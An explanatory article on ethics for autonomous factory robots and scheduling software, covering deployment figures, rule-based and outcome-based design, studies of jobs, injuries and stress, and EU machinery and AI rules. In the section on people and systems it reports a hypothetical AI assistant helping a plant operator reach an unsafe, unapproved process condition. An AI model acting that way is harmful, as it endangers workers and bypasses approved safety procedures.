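# Ethical constraints on autonomous robots and decision models in manufacturing

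## What does a factory robot decide, and where does ethics come in?

Ethical constraints on autonomous robots in manufacturing are limits on what a robot, or the software that directs it, may do to the people in and around a factory. Some are familiar, such as the rule that a driverless truck must stop when someone steps in front of it. Others rarely appear in a safety manual, such as a duty not to send a supervisor more alerts than one person can handle. The subject draws on safety engineering, labour law, moral philosophy and artificial intelligence (AI). It has become practical because software now makes choices that a dispatcher or foreman used to make, such as which way a vehicle drives, who gets which task and when an alarm sounds.

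A *decision model* is software that turns data about a factory into a choice of this kind. An *ethical requirement* is a condition on how a system may treat people, stated precisely enough that someone can check afterwards whether the system met it.

### The machines

Most factory robots are arms. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the trade association that compiles the industry's statistics, uses the International Organization for Standardization's definition of an industrial robot: an automatically controlled, reprogrammable manipulator that can serve several purposes and has three or more programmable axes. The IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) reports that factories worldwide had 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier. Factories installed more than 600,000 that year, 59% of them in China, and the IFR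 forecasts 655,000 installations for 2026.

A traditional robot arm works inside a cage that keeps people out of its reach while the gate is shut. A collaborative arm, or cobot, works beside people without heavy fencing. Inzonex's *State of Industrial Automation & Robotics 2026*, which draws on IFR data, puts cobots at nearly 12% of installations in 2024. Without the fence, protection depends much more on software. *Navigating Ethical AI Challenges in the Industrial Sector*, by Tan and Hoffmann (2026), researchers at the automation company ABB, describes how this works. Learning algorithms distinguish ordinary interactions with a person from collisions. When the controller identifies a possible collision, it slows the arm and disengages to avoid pressing on the person with excessive force. A planner can also choose the arm's path and speed so that any contact stays within a limit on power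 and force.

Mobile robots carry parts between stores, machines and loading docks. An automated guided vehicle (AGV) traditionally follows a marked track, while an autonomous mobile robot (AMR) plans its own route around obstacles. IFR counts these machines as professional service robots, so they are not included in the 5 million. Suppliers sold 117,500 transport and logistics robots in 2025, up 21%, according to an IFR release printed by LiveNews.co.nz, *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). That figure comes from a sample of 238 suppliers and does not separate factories from warehouses and other sites.

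Humanoid robots attract the most attention but so far do little factory work. Customers bought about 7,000 for industrial and professional use in 2025, according to IFR data (Reuters, 2026, *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year*). Many went to research institutions or to companies that use them to generate training data. Carmakers were running pilots with single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers of robots.

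Shipments of humanoid robots have since jumped. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) counts more than 22,000 in the first half of 2026, of which 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to warehousing and logistics. That makes roughly 2,900 humanoids for factories, about one for every hundred industrial robots that factories install in six months. Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) reports that Counterpoint's total for the year had passed 38,000 by the end of September, but that most of the third quarter's growth came from parks, shops and other public venues.

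Market research firms disagree about how humanoid robots are used. IDC puts about 30% of first-half shipments in real-world work of any kind, according to *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026). Smart Analytics Global puts more than 70% in industrial and commercial applications, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*. Different definitions may explain part of the gap, since "commercial" can include a robot that greets shoppers.

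At BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, humanoid robots from Figure AI loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts over 11 months. Sellers notes that each such deployment covers one task in one controlled area, and reports a forecast by the consultancy Gartner that fewer than 20 companies will have humanoids in production use in manufacturing or supply chains through 2028. Many humanoids also still need a remote human operator, according to the IFR release in LiveNews.co.nz. That operator makes some of the choices that an observer might credit to the robot. For now, the ethical questions about factory robots mostly concern cobots, mobile robots and the software that schedules and monitors work.

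### The software that decides

The oldest kind of decision model is a fixed program. An engineer writes down the robot's motions and the conditions for them, for example that the arm halts when someone breaks a light beam. Anyone who can read the program can predict what the machine will do.

An optimiser instead searches for the option that minimises a quantity the engineer has chosen, within limits the engineer has set. For example, fleet software might assign deliveries to keep total driving time low. Effects on the people on the floor, such as lost time or fright, influence its choice only if the engineer included them in the quantity or the limits.

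A robot with a learned policy gets its behaviour from training on recorded data or from trial and error. Counterpoint Research reports that the robot maker Galbot has developed vision-language-action models for industrial sites. Models of this type map camera images and an instruction to movements. They contain no specific line of code that makes the robot slow down near a person.

Tan and Hoffmann list three reasons for factories to accept this: a detailed physical model of every machine costs too much, production systems are too complex to simulate in real time, and companies overhaul plants every couple of years without updating the engineering data. But learned models have variable output and uncertain behaviour over their lifetime, while industrial customers expect a system to run reliably and deterministically for five to ten years or longer.

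In practice, engineers mix these approaches. In *Safe Human Robot Navigation in Warehouse Scenario*, Farrell, Li and colleagues (2025) combined open-source fleet software with a learned safety component based on control barrier functions. These mathematical functions define the safe states and are used to correct any command that would take the robot out of them. In their experiments, several types of robot avoided fixed and moving obstacles, including pedestrians.

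### One delivery, step by step

A mobile robot, for example, may have to bring a crate of parts from a store to an assembly station. It can take a short route through an aisle where workers walk and pick parts, or a longer, nearly empty route round the back of the hall.

The decision begins with *off-line data*, records that exist before the robot has to choose: the floor map, the shift roster, the stock of materials, the maintenance state of the machines, the list of pending deliveries, and perhaps a log of where people walked in past weeks. *On-line data* arrive while the robot is deciding, from its laser scanner, camera, wheels and battery, and from the sensors and actuators of the machines it serves. Most industrial data are time series or tables from machines. Tan and Hoffmann add that engineers cannot simply pool data even from two machines of the same type, because each is set up differently,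 so factories often train their models on small, sparse datasets.

From both kinds of data, the model predicts how many people will be in the aisle when the robot gets there and how long it will take to pass them. *Congestion-Aware Robot Tour Planning in Crowded Environments* (2026) describes one planner that does this. It predicts people's paths using a map of how people tend to move through each part of a space, trained on recordings of real human movement. It then builds those predictions into a Markov decision process, a model that lists the situations a robot can be in, the actions open to it, the probability that an action leads from one situation to another, and the penalty for each step. Solving it gives the plan with the best expected outcome, taking into account how crowds affect the robot's progress.

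The robot next chooses a route and then acts, using live data to keep correcting its plan. *Vision-Based Human Awareness Estimation for Enhanced Safety and Efficiency of AMRs* (2026) reviews two common methods. In one, the robot detects and tracks workers by camera and enters them in a cost map, a grid that gives each cell a number for how undesirable it is to drive there. In the other, the software draws a protective zone around each person, and the robot halts or retreats whenever someone comes too close.

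Every one of these steps can harm a person or put them at some lesser disadvantage. The roster and the walking log describe identifiable people, and a log kept to steer robots away from workers can also be used to see who walks slowly. A prediction can be wrong because the foreman moved a workbench last week and the map is still based on workers' old habits. If the robot takes the short route, the pickers in the aisle bear the risk, whereas if it takes the long one, the parts come late and the people at the assembly station have to wait. A collision becomes possible only when the robot acts, and safety engineering has always covered that part.

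Some planners also account for whether a person has noticed the robot. *Vision-Based Human Awareness Estimation* describes earlier work in which robots took shorter, smoother paths, or moved more assertively in tight spaces, when their planners treated people nearby as aware of them. This improves efficiency, but the worker then has to help avoid collisions by watching the robot while doing another job. As of April 2026, no published system had inferred this awareness from a warehouse robot's own camera and used it to steer the robot.

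### The ethics of people and the ethics of systems

Once one model merges the factory's records with its live readings and acts on the result, a question arises that codes of conduct for engineers do not settle. Is it enough that the people who build, buy and run the model behave ethically, or should the model itself follow ethical rules? Those who want the rules in the model can point to the aisle. The robot picks a route many times a shift, and no person reviews each choice, so whatever consideration the pickers get has to be in the model already. (Who answers for the consequences, if person and machine share the decision, is a separate matter.)

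In *Ethical stakes of Industry 4.0*, the French engineering researchers Trentesaux and Caillaud (2020) discuss production in which networks link machines, sensors and software, usually called Industry 4.0. They hold that ethical behaviour there concerns both humans and autonomous systems, and they describe the goal as the ethical design and use of systems that are themselves ethical. Calling a system's behaviour ethical can simply mean that its actions satisfy conditions people have set, without implying that the system has a conscience.

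A conscientious engineer can build a vehicle that treats people badly in a situation nobody foresaw. People can also use a well-behaved system for a bad purpose. Trentesaux and Caillaud warn that a company could divert operator tracking from its safety purpose, or use sensors meant for workers' wellbeing to raise profits. Tan and Hoffmann describe a case that combines both problems. An operator in a process plant asks an AI assistant how to bring the process into an unsafe condition that looks more profitable, and the assistant uses what it has learned about similar plants to give instructions that aren't in any approved procedure. They think the remedy depends on both the assistant's design and its users' awareness.

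Tan and Hoffmann report that industrial companies have put considerable effort into research that would count as AI ethics, but mostly without using the word "ethics". They offer several likely reasons: people in industry tend to see ethics as opposed to business goals, engineers may not realise that the term covers their work, and large companies leave ethical matters to separate legal, integrity and sustainability departments. A search for "ethics" in the manufacturing literature will therefore miss much relevant engineering, such as the force limits on a cobot.

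### Rules and results

Moral philosophy offers two main ways to specify what a system should do. According to *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses* (2017), deontology starts from the question "what is my duty?" and answers it with universal laws. A *deontological rule* permits or forbids an act whatever its results. Under such a rule, the vehicle stops for a person even if the delay halts the assembly line. The paper adds that this approach matches how both specialists and the public imagine an ethical machine, and that students may find it similar to working from axioms. Deontology leaves open which rules are right and how they apply to a given decision.

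The word "deontological" has a second use in robotics that can confuse readers. *Fairness and Bias in Robot Learning* (2022) notes that it can refer to developers' ethical stance towards the effects of their work, as well as to rules that govern the robot's behaviour. A professional code that engineers sign is deontological in the developers' sense, but it doesn't put any rules into a robot.

A *consequentialist choice* compares the expected results of the options and takes the best. *Fairness and Bias in Robot Learning* observes that utilitarianism, the version that adds up welfare, is popular in robotics because it lets designers put numbers on the benefit or harm a robot can cause. Those numbers depend on earlier judgments. *Responsible Autonomy* (2017) lists what any consequentialist theory has to settle first: which consequences count as good, who is the primary beneficiary, how to judge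 the consequences and who judges them. In the aisle, this means settling whether a picker's irritation counts or only an injury, whether minutes the company saves can make up for a risk to the pickers, and whether the production manager, the safety officer or the pickers decide how much risk a saved minute is worth.

The delivery robot behaves differently under the two patterns. Under the rule "never enter the aisle while anyone is in it", it takes the long way even when the only person present is standing at the far end behind a barrier. People who prefer comparing results worry about such pointless detours and the late parts. A robot that compares results would use the aisle on a quiet night and avoid it at the change of shift, which seems sensible. Defenders of rules worry because it would also drive through a crowd if the delivery were urgent enough, unless someone had set a limit that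 urgency could not override.

### What is at stake besides injury

Trentesaux and Caillaud illustrate the field with a table of thirteen stakes. For each, they mark whether a human or an autonomous system is acting, and whether the conduct follows the deontological pattern, the consequentialist one or both. The version below groups their unordered list by what each entry protects.

| Protects | Stake | Whose conduct | Pattern |
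|---|---|---|---|
| Body | An intelligent AGV always stops in front of operators | System | Rule |
| Body | A defective AGV that cannot stop does its best to avoid the operator | System | Both |
| Body | An intelligent product that detects an operator lying on the floor triggers an alarm | System | Rule |
| Body | A cobot anticipates human errors and acts if the risk is too great | System | Both |
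| Body | In an emergency, a supervision system guides operators to exits while minimising the number of injured | System | Both |
| Body | A production machine can shut itself down if it evaluates that a decision would harm people | System | Results |
| Body | A production machine learns to limit its operator's fatigue and stress | System | Both |
| Skill | A monitoring system considers the risk that people lose their skills or rely on it too much | System | Both |
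| Privacy | A monitoring system never discloses operators' performance | System | Rule |
| Privacy | A maintenance worker never spies on company data in a sensor under repair | Human | Rule |
| Attention | A monitoring system never overloads a supervisor with requests, and never asks for a reaction without ensuring that the supervisor understands the situation | System | Rule |
| All of these | A researcher uses an ethics-aware method to design and test systems | Human | Both |
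| All of these | A production system monitors the risk of sabotage and attack | System | Both |

Two of the entries are about AGVs. A working AGV can obey the rule "always stop". If its brakes fail, it cannot, so the software has to compare the remaining options of swerving left, swerving right or hitting the rack. That may be why the entry for the defective vehicle is one of the seven, out of thirteen, that carry both labels.

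Entries in the table can also conflict. A machine that limits its operator's fatigue has to measure fatigue, or something close to it, and that measurement resembles the performance data that another entry forbids the system to disclose. Whether one factory can comply with both entries depends on who can read the data and for how long, which the table does not specify.

The list is a set of examples. It isn't based on a survey of workers or a count of incidents, so it doesn't show which of these harms are common. The paper states that there were no known applications in industrial production at the time, direct or indirect, of the ethical rules and consequence-predicting simulations developed for other machines.

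The table does support Trentesaux and Caillaud's claim that ethics is wider than safety. They use the philosopher Paul Ricoeur's definition of ethics: a good life, with and for others, in just institutions. Safety engineering puts protective rules into machines, which they see as a deontological approach that narrows "good" to "safe". A monitoring system that publishes each worker's speed, or one that leaves operators unable to run the line without it, can pass every test of physical safety. The delivery robot could cross the aisle a hundred times a day without touching anyone and still make the pickers look up each time. One reason engineers give for leaving ethics alone, according to Trentesaux and Caillaud, is that safety studies suffice. The two do not want to replace those studies, and suggest that ethical models take safety constraints into account to stay within the law. However, a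 good life is harder to measure than the force of an impact, and they themselves decline to say precisely what it is.

### The fire alarm

Trentesaux and Caillaud's central dilemma concerns one entry in the table, the emergency system that guides people to exits. When fire breaks out in an older factory, the system sounds an alarm and people find their own way out. In a newer factory, workers may wear or carry sensors that show where they are. The supervision system could then simulate different escape plans, estimate the casualties under each, and advise every worker which way to go. This could reduce total casualties, but it may also require the software to assign a cost or a value to each major injury or to each worker.

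If the company has this technology but the system only sounds the alarm, some people may die who would have survived with guidance. Is that ethical? If the system does guide people, is it ethical for software to calculate who can be saved?

A simple case shows why the calculation is hard to avoid. Suppose ten people are near the fire, and only six can get through the closer exit before smoke fills the corridor. The plan with the fewest expected injuries sends the other four the long way round. One of those four might have been safer running for the closer exit, so the plan puts that person at greater risk for the sake of the others. The instruction to minimise the number of injured people also involves value judgements. It counts every person equally, which many would accept, but it also counts a broken wrist the same as a death until someone assigns them different weights. It covers only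 the people whom the system can locate, so it leaves out a visitor without a sensor.

The plain alarm is not neutral either, since it favours people who know the building and can move fast. A designer might look for a compromise, such as a system that shows everyone which exits are blocked and lets them choose a route. This system assigns no one to the longer route, but people may crowd into the same corridor, which the guidance was meant to prevent. Trentesaux and Caillaud leave the question open.

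## What do factory robots do to the people who work with them?

Factory robots affect people's jobs, bodies and working days all the time, whereas an evacuation system may never have to choose between workers. Economists have studied employment and wages most closely, and injury records give a fair picture of safety. Research on stress, skill, monitoring and the meaning people find in their work relies less on measurements and more on interviews, reviews and arguments.

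Most of the large studies rely on the IFR's counts of industrial robots, so they describe mainly programmed arms and leave out mobile robots. In *ELSA in Industrial Robotics*, a review of the ethical, legal and social aspects of factory robots, Studley and Winfield (2020) caution that such results relate more to the previous generation of machines than to cobots.

### Jobs and wages

*Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) gives the best-known estimate for the United States. It compares commuting zones, which roughly match local labour markets, between 1990 and 2007. One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of a zone's population in work by 0.39 percentage points and wages by 0.77%. That is about six jobs lost per robot, including jobs in local shops and services that lost custom when factory workers earned less. Other regions gained from cheaper goods and higher capital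 income, so the estimated national loss is smaller, at 0.2 percentage points of employment and 0.42% of wages, or about 3.3 jobs per robot. Workers in routine manual and assembly jobs lost most.

*The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) applied the same approach to 402 German regions between 1994 and 2014 and got a different answer. Each robot meant about 1.7 fewer jobs in manufacturing but about 2 more elsewhere, mostly in services that firms buy from other firms, such as IT, cleaning and security. The net effect on employment was close to zero. When the standard error allows for similar shocks to regions with similar industries, the estimated manufacturing loss is only about 1.6 times that error, below the usual threshold of about 2 for statistical significance.

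Dauth and colleagues used German social security records to trace how robots affected individual workers. People already working in manufacturing became more likely to stay at their original plant, often in a new and better-paid role. Those who had to leave their plant lost a significant part of their earnings, even though average earnings barely changed. Young people found fewer openings in manufacturing and started in services instead, and more of them went to university.

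Newer European studies also find small or mixed effects. *Engines of Change* (Bělín, 2026) covers Slovakia, which builds more cars per head than any other country. The effects on pay and job separations were close to zero, with margins of error narrow enough to rule out large effects. The Slovak records don't include working hours, so they cannot show whether people worked longer for the same pay.

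*Robots, ICT and employment* (Bosone, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) compares sectors in 20 EU countries between 1995 and 2020. In sectors that already had robots in 1995, a one-standard-deviation increase in robots was associated with employment growth 0.8 percentage points a year higher if the sector then invested little in information and communication technology (ICT), and 0.4 points lower if it invested heavily. Sectors that started without robots tended to gain jobs at either level of ICT investment. Bosone and colleagues suggest that a sector's first robots may require extra staff, while workers who already know the technology are easier to replace with more of it. These are correlations, and the result for sectors with robots in 1995 rests on fewer than 80 of the 301 country-sector pairs.

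*Robots vs. Workers* (Guarascio, Piccirillo and Reljic, 2025), a meta-analysis of 644 estimates from 33 studies of robots' effect on employment, found a minimal relationship overall, but adverse effects in some settings, including the United States and manufacturing. *Robots and wages* (2025), a meta-analysis of 2,468 estimates from 55 papers, found an average wage effect close to zero.

Even when the average effect is near zero, the risk can fall on the people with the fewest resources to cope with it. *How exposed is work to robotics?* (2026) compares exposure across occupations and finds that it is higher in jobs with lower pay (a rank correlation of −0.42) and lower educational requirements (−0.71).

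### How researchers isolate the effect of robots

The IFR counts robots by country and industry, not by town. Researchers therefore estimate each region's exposure from the industries it had at the start:

*predicted exposure of a region = the sum, over all industries, of (the industry's share of the region's workers) × (robots the industry added nationally per thousand workers)*

If 30% of a town's workers make cars, carmakers nationally added 100 robots per thousand workers, and the town's other industries added none, the town's predicted exposure is 30 robots per thousand workers. This calculation assumes every carmaker added robots at the national rate, so it counts robots even at a plant that bought none.

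A second problem is that companies buy robots for reasons that also affect jobs. A carmaker with full order books may buy robots and hire people in the same year, which makes robots look good for employment. Another may buy robots while cutting staff because sales are falling. Researchers therefore use robot adoption in the same industries abroad as an *instrument*, a variable that predicts domestic robot use but should affect local jobs only through it. They estimate how much of each region's exposure to robots the foreign figures predict, then relate jobs and wages to only that part. A strike in Detroit cannot cause Swedish factories to buy robots, so this method filters out purely American causes. Acemoglu and Restrepo used data from European countries that were ahead of the United States in robotics, and Dauth and colleagues used data from seven European countries to study Germany.

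The method fails if something hits the same industry everywhere. Cheap imports, for instance, could push manufacturers on both sides of the Atlantic to buy robots and cut staff, and the estimate would then wrongly attribute the job cuts to the robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge this weakness. They controlled for imports and other technologies, and checked that the zones most exposed to robots were not already following different trends between 1970 and 1990. These checks make a hidden common cause less likely, but they cannot exclude one that began after 1990. Bělín used robot adoption in countries outside Europe, which removes shocks confined to Europe but not worldwide ones.

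Comparing regions also shows only how each region did relative to the others. To get a national total, researchers have to make assumptions about how regions trade with each other, so the figure of 3.3 jobs lost per robot depends more on Acemoglu and Restrepo's economic model than the local figure of six does.

### Why countries differ

Institutions seem to explain part of the difference between the United States and Germany. Within Germany, Dauth and colleagues found that robots displaced manufacturing workers mainly in regions where unions were weak. They suggest that costly dismissals give companies a reason to move workers to new tasks in the same plant. Germany's industries matter too. The new service jobs came from robots in car production, and because Germany exports many cars, higher productivity in that industry could increase sales.

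Some of the disagreement comes from which firms researchers study. According to *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* (2026), French and Spanish firms that adopted robots grew at the expense of their competitors. A study that follows only the adopters counts the jobs they add but misses the jobs their competitors cut.

Selective reporting may also contribute to the gap. *Robots and wages* finds little sign of it in general, but finds that research on the United States favours negative results. This is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because Dauth and colleagues repeated the American method and still found that service jobs made up for the lost factory jobs.

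### Injuries

Robots can prevent injuries by taking over heavy or dangerous tasks, but they can also cause them. Few direct accidents appear in the available records. *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Brauner, Glawe and Ziefle, 2026) cites a count of 77 reported robot accidents between 2015 and 2024. Stationary robots caused 54 of them, with amputations and fractures to the head and torso, and mobile robots caused 23, mostly fractures of the leg and foot. Changes to people's daily work have larger effects than these accidents.

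Most of the evidence on factories is favourable. *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health* (Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues, 2022) matched US workplace injury reports from 2005 to 2011 with regional robot exposure, using European robot adoption as the instrument. An extra 1.34 robots per thousand workers (one standard deviation) reduced injuries by about 1.2 a year per 100 full-time workers, or 16% of the average. In manufacturing the reduction was 1.75, or 28%. The rates are per hour worked, so they do not fall merely because a factory employs fewer people. Robot exposure grew by much less than one standard deviation over those years, and Gihleb and colleagues attribute about 0.33 fewer injuries per 100 workers to that growth.

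*The impact of robots on workplace injuries and deaths* (De Simone, Guarascio and Reljic, 2025) linked robots to fewer injuries and deaths in EU manufacturing between 2011 and 2019. A 10% increase in robots reduced injuries by about 2%, according to a summary by the think tank ITIF (2025). The benefit did not extend to every economy, according to Social Europe's article on the study, *Robots Boost Workplace Safety, But Only in High-tech and Well-protected Economies*. VoxChina's *Robots as Guardians* attributes the fall in injuries in China almost entirely to existing occupations becoming safer, rather than to people changing or losing jobs.

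The evidence that robots raise injuries comes mainly from Amazon's warehouses, where people work at the pace of mobile robots, as they increasingly do in factory logistics. Tech Brew's *Injury rates were reportedly 50% higher at Amazon's robotic warehouses* (2020) describes an analysis of internal records by Reveal, an investigative news organisation. OnLabor quotes a similar comparison by a coalition of unions, while GeekWire prints Amazon's figures, which suggest the opposite. The most detailed study, *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2023), examined more than 140 US warehouses, according to Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*.

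| Comparison | Data | Robotic sites compared with other Amazon sites |
|---|---|---|
| Reveal, in Tech Brew | Over 150 warehouses, four years of records | Injury rate 50% higher |
| Union coalition, in OnLabor | 2019 | Serious injuries more than 54% higher, at 7.9 per 100 workers |
| Burtch and colleagues | 2016–2020 | Severe injuries 40% lower, non-severe injuries 77% higher |
| Amazon, in GeekWire | 2022 | Recordable incidents 15% lower, lost-time incidents 18% lower |

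Whether robots appear to reduce serious injuries depends on how those injuries are defined. Burtch and colleagues define a severe injury as one that keeps a person off work, such as a broken bone. Non-severe injuries include sprains and repetitive strain that lead to lighter duties but no absence. If robots cut severe injuries by 40% and raise non-severe ones by 77%, total injuries rise wherever there were originally more than about half as many non-severe injuries as severe ones. Robots could therefore appear harmful if light-duty cases count as "serious", but helpful in the same buildings if only absences count. Amazon disputed Reveal's definition of a serious injury on similar grounds, and said that the recovery time Amazon grants inflated the numbers.

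Definitions don't fully explain the difference, because Amazon's 2022 figures show fewer incidents of both kinds. Either conditions changed after 2020 or the records are not comparable. In a report, the US Senate HELP Committee accuses the company of manipulating injury data to make its warehouses look safer than they are.

Robots can make factories safer and warehouses more dangerous if the outcome depends on which tasks they leave to people and how fast people have to do them. Amazon's robots took over heavy lifting and long walks. The remaining pickers did fewer kinds of task at a higher speed, and Burtch and colleagues attribute at least part of the increase in minor injuries to that speed. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025) adds that the increase was sharpest around Prime Day and the winter holidays. This supports the explanation, since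 the building and its robots are the same in those weeks and the main change is the volume of orders.

The two strongest studies differ on which injuries robots prevent. Gihleb and colleagues found that in the US, milder injuries fell but those that kept people off work did not, while Burtch and colleagues found the reverse at Amazon. Gihleb and colleagues note that reporting problems may make their figures on absences less reliable. They also estimate robot use for whole regions, so they cannot compare workers beside robots with workers in plants that have none. Burtch and colleagues can compare robotic sites with conventional ones, but only within Amazon, which is known for demanding targets.

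### Pace and stress

Burtch and colleagues also analysed thousands of online posts by Amazon warehouse workers. Workers at robotic sites said the work was less physically exhausting than at older sites. They also reported picking targets that were in some cases two to three times as high, and work so repetitive that some burned out and others "zoned out". The posts include both praise and complaints, which makes them more credible than a collection of grievances, though they are not a random sample. Studley and Winfield quote a worker who got used to walking 15 miles a day but found the mental stress of keeping up with a robot's productivity standards a bigger problem.

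Robots can also harm the mental health of people who never work beside one. Gihleb and colleagues found that a one-standard-deviation increase in a US region's exposure to robots raised the number of days on which residents reported poor mental health by 14.9% and deaths from drug or alcohol abuse by 10.5%, but had no significant effect on suicides. In Germany they found no significant effect on mental health or job satisfaction, which they think is because robots there did not cause disruptive job losses. They note that Abeliansky and Beulmann, using similar German data and a different method, did find a decline in mental health. If Gihleb and colleagues are right about the cause, much of the American harm comes from fear of losing work, and making robots gentler to work with would not reduce it.

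### Skill, autonomy and meaning

German manufacturing work became slightly less routine as robots spread. Dauth and colleagues' estimates imply that the average region's extra robots, about 4.6 per thousand workers, moved roughly 0.4 percentage points of manufacturing tasks from routine to abstract work, with a wide margin of error. Part of the shift came from people changing occupation, so it doesn't show that any one job became more interesting.

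More demanding work is not an improvement for everyone. In *Where Are We At?*, a review of ethical research on human-robot collaboration, Callari, Oostveen and colleagues (2023) ask whether every employee of a future factory must take on creative tasks to keep a job, including those who are comfortable with routine ones. Studley and Winfield warn that people in low-skilled roles may have to adapt to harder ones that overburden them.

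The same two authors explain why work can matter beyond pay. People get self-esteem from being competent and from having others recognise it, and working together shows them that they depend on one another. A robot could weaken these benefits by taking over the skilled work and leaving its operator to load parts, though it could also take over the dull work. Neither review reports a measured effect of factory robots on how meaningful people find their work, and Callari and colleagues say the ethical questions facing shop-floor workers are under-explored.

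### Being monitored

Studley and Winfield discuss a method called MATE, for "measure, adapt and teach", which adjusts the rate of work to each operator's physical ability, skill and experience. It could prevent the kind of strain that Amazon's workers describe. But it also continuously evaluates operators' performance, and a slow worker may fear stigma or replacement.

Studley and Winfield add that workplaces tend to be coercive, because people whose livelihood depends on accepting a technology are not free to decline it. They describe an arms race in which workers try to avoid surveillance, managers take this as a sign that they have something to hide, and more surveillance follows. Callari and colleagues want clearer policy on the purposes for which a company may use such performance data once they travel from the shop floor to middle and top management. (How the reuse of these data can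 be checked is a question for the audit of data and training.)

### What workers ask for

Studley and Winfield report that factory employees interviewed about cobots worry mainly about unemployment, although they also recognise that the machines could help them. Such opinions are easily swayed. When Brauner and colleagues randomly gave 1,150 people in Germany a positive or negative newspaper article about cobots, the article changed how they rated the risks, benefits and value of working with robots in general. Among those who read a negative article, people who saw more risk gave less weight to the benefits.

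Design studies avoid some of this by letting workers try a machine on a task they know. Mol, Peternel and colleagues (2025), in *Achieving Meaningful Collaboration*, did this at the Dutch airline KLM's engine workshop. The task was blending, or smoothing out damage on a jet engine's fan blade. The team first built a simplified version in a laboratory and varied how the person and the robot divided the work. The division affected how participants rated their workload, their acceptance of the system and their wellbeing, which the researchers defined as autonomy, competence, usefulness and engagement. Participants also developed different strategies, so the team concluded that the robot's help should adapt to the individual. The short paper gives no figures, so the size of these effects is unknown.

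The researchers then took a prototype cobot to the workshop and interviewed the mechanics. The mechanics asked for a different hardware configuration, a layout easier on the body and software easier to use. They also proposed a mechanical device in place of the robot. In response, the team built a flexible robot that workers could adjust to their own way of doing the job, and a purely mechanical aid for one type of fan blade. The mechanical aid costs less, and it let people without robotics expertise show the engineers how the task should be done.

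### What a decision model can change

A decision model has the most influence over pace. If software decides how quickly parts or shelves reach a person, an engineer can limit the number of tasks it sends per hour or make it slow down as a shift goes on. George Mason University's article recommends realistic performance goals and task rotation. A scheduler can rotate tasks by moving a worker to packing after an hour of picking, instead of assigning each job to whoever does it fastest.

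The model also controls how close a mobile robot passes to people and how fast it approaches, which affects both the risk of foot injuries and the strain of watching out for it. In a shared task like blending, the controller determines how much of the work the person leads.

These limits work only as far as management allows. Suppose a scheduler may send each picker at most 200 items an hour, ten pickers are on shift, and the company has promised customers 2,500 items an hour. The model can stay within the limit and miss the target by 500 items, or it can report the conflict, but it cannot hire the three extra pickers needed to meet the target. If a manager raises the limit to 250, the model will meet the target within its new limit, and the extra injuries will result from the manager's decision.

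Software that monitors workers can use a worker's position to steer a robot and then delete the position data, but the employer decides whether to install the sensors and who may see the results.

Constraints on a robot's behaviour cannot prevent the losses that Acemoglu and Restrepo measured. The employer's decision to automate, and the laws and unions that influence it, determine the number of jobs, the wages, whether a displaced welder gets retraining and whether a school leaver gets a first job in the plant. They also determine the choice that KLM's mechanics raised, whether to use a robot for a task at all or a mechanical aid instead.

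## Which ethical requirements apply, and who sets them?

EU law already places some limits on how factory robots and software may treat workers, but most of the relevant provisions have not yet taken effect. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, usually called the Machinery Regulation, sets health and safety requirements for the design of machines. It applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. The AI Act of 2024 bans some uses of AI and classes others as "high-risk", with extra duties for companies that supply or use such systems. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Regulation 2026/1744), in force since 27 July 2026, changed how the two laws interact.

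| What the software does | Main EU rule | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Detects people and stops the machine | Machinery Regulation, with AI requirements to follow | 20 January 2027; additions due by 2 August 2028 |
| Sets the pace of an operator's work | Machinery Regulation, section on ergonomics | 20 January 2027 |
| Assigns tasks by personal traits, or evaluates workers | AI Act, high-risk employment category | 2 December 2027 |
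| Infers workers' emotions | AI Act, ban with medical and safety exceptions | 2 February 2025 |
| Picks routes to save time, while a separate safety system prevents collisions | General machinery rules only | 20 January 2027 |

### What the Machinery Regulation requires

According to its preamble, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 replaced the old directive because newer machines can learn new actions and become more autonomous, and because the European Commission had found gaps in the product safety law that covered them.

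The regulation's term for this is "self-evolving behaviour". Before selling a machine, the manufacturer has to assess its risks, including hazards that could arise as its behaviour evolves in the intended way. If a mobile robot adjusts its cornering speed from experience, for example, the manufacturer has to consider the speeds it could learn as well as the speed it starts with.

The Machinery Regulation also sets hard constraints, which are limits a machine may never cross, regardless of the benefit. The control system must keep a self-evolving machine within its defined task and movement space, and people must always be able to correct the machine. Even while it is learning, the machine may not change its own settings or rules if the change could create a hazard. The delivery robot may learn a different route, but it may not learn to shrink the zone in which it stops for people.

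Safety software must also record data about its decisions, which must remain available for a year. The data may be used only to demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request. This provision does not give an injured worker or a safety representative a right to see them.

The section on ergonomics requires designers to eliminate the operator's discomfort, fatigue, and physical and psychological stress, or reduce them to the minimum possible. Designers must allow for differences in operators' strength and stamina, and avoid work rates set by the machine and monitoring tasks that need long concentration. Where relevant, a self-evolving machine should communicate to its operators what it is going to do and why. A separate provision on moving parts requires protection against contact and against the stress of interacting with the machine, suited to whether people work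 with the machine or only share a space with it.

The reference to work rate concerns the kind of fast picking that Burtch and colleagues linked to minor injuries at Amazon. But the requirement applies to the manufacturer, who designs for the intended conditions of use, and not to a warehouse manager who raises the hourly target. The ergonomics section also protects only the "operator", meaning someone who installs, runs, adjusts, maintains, cleans, repairs or moves the machine. A picker who shares an aisle with the delivery robot is not its operator, so only the shorter provision about shared space applies. The regulation gives no figure for the "minimum possible" stress.

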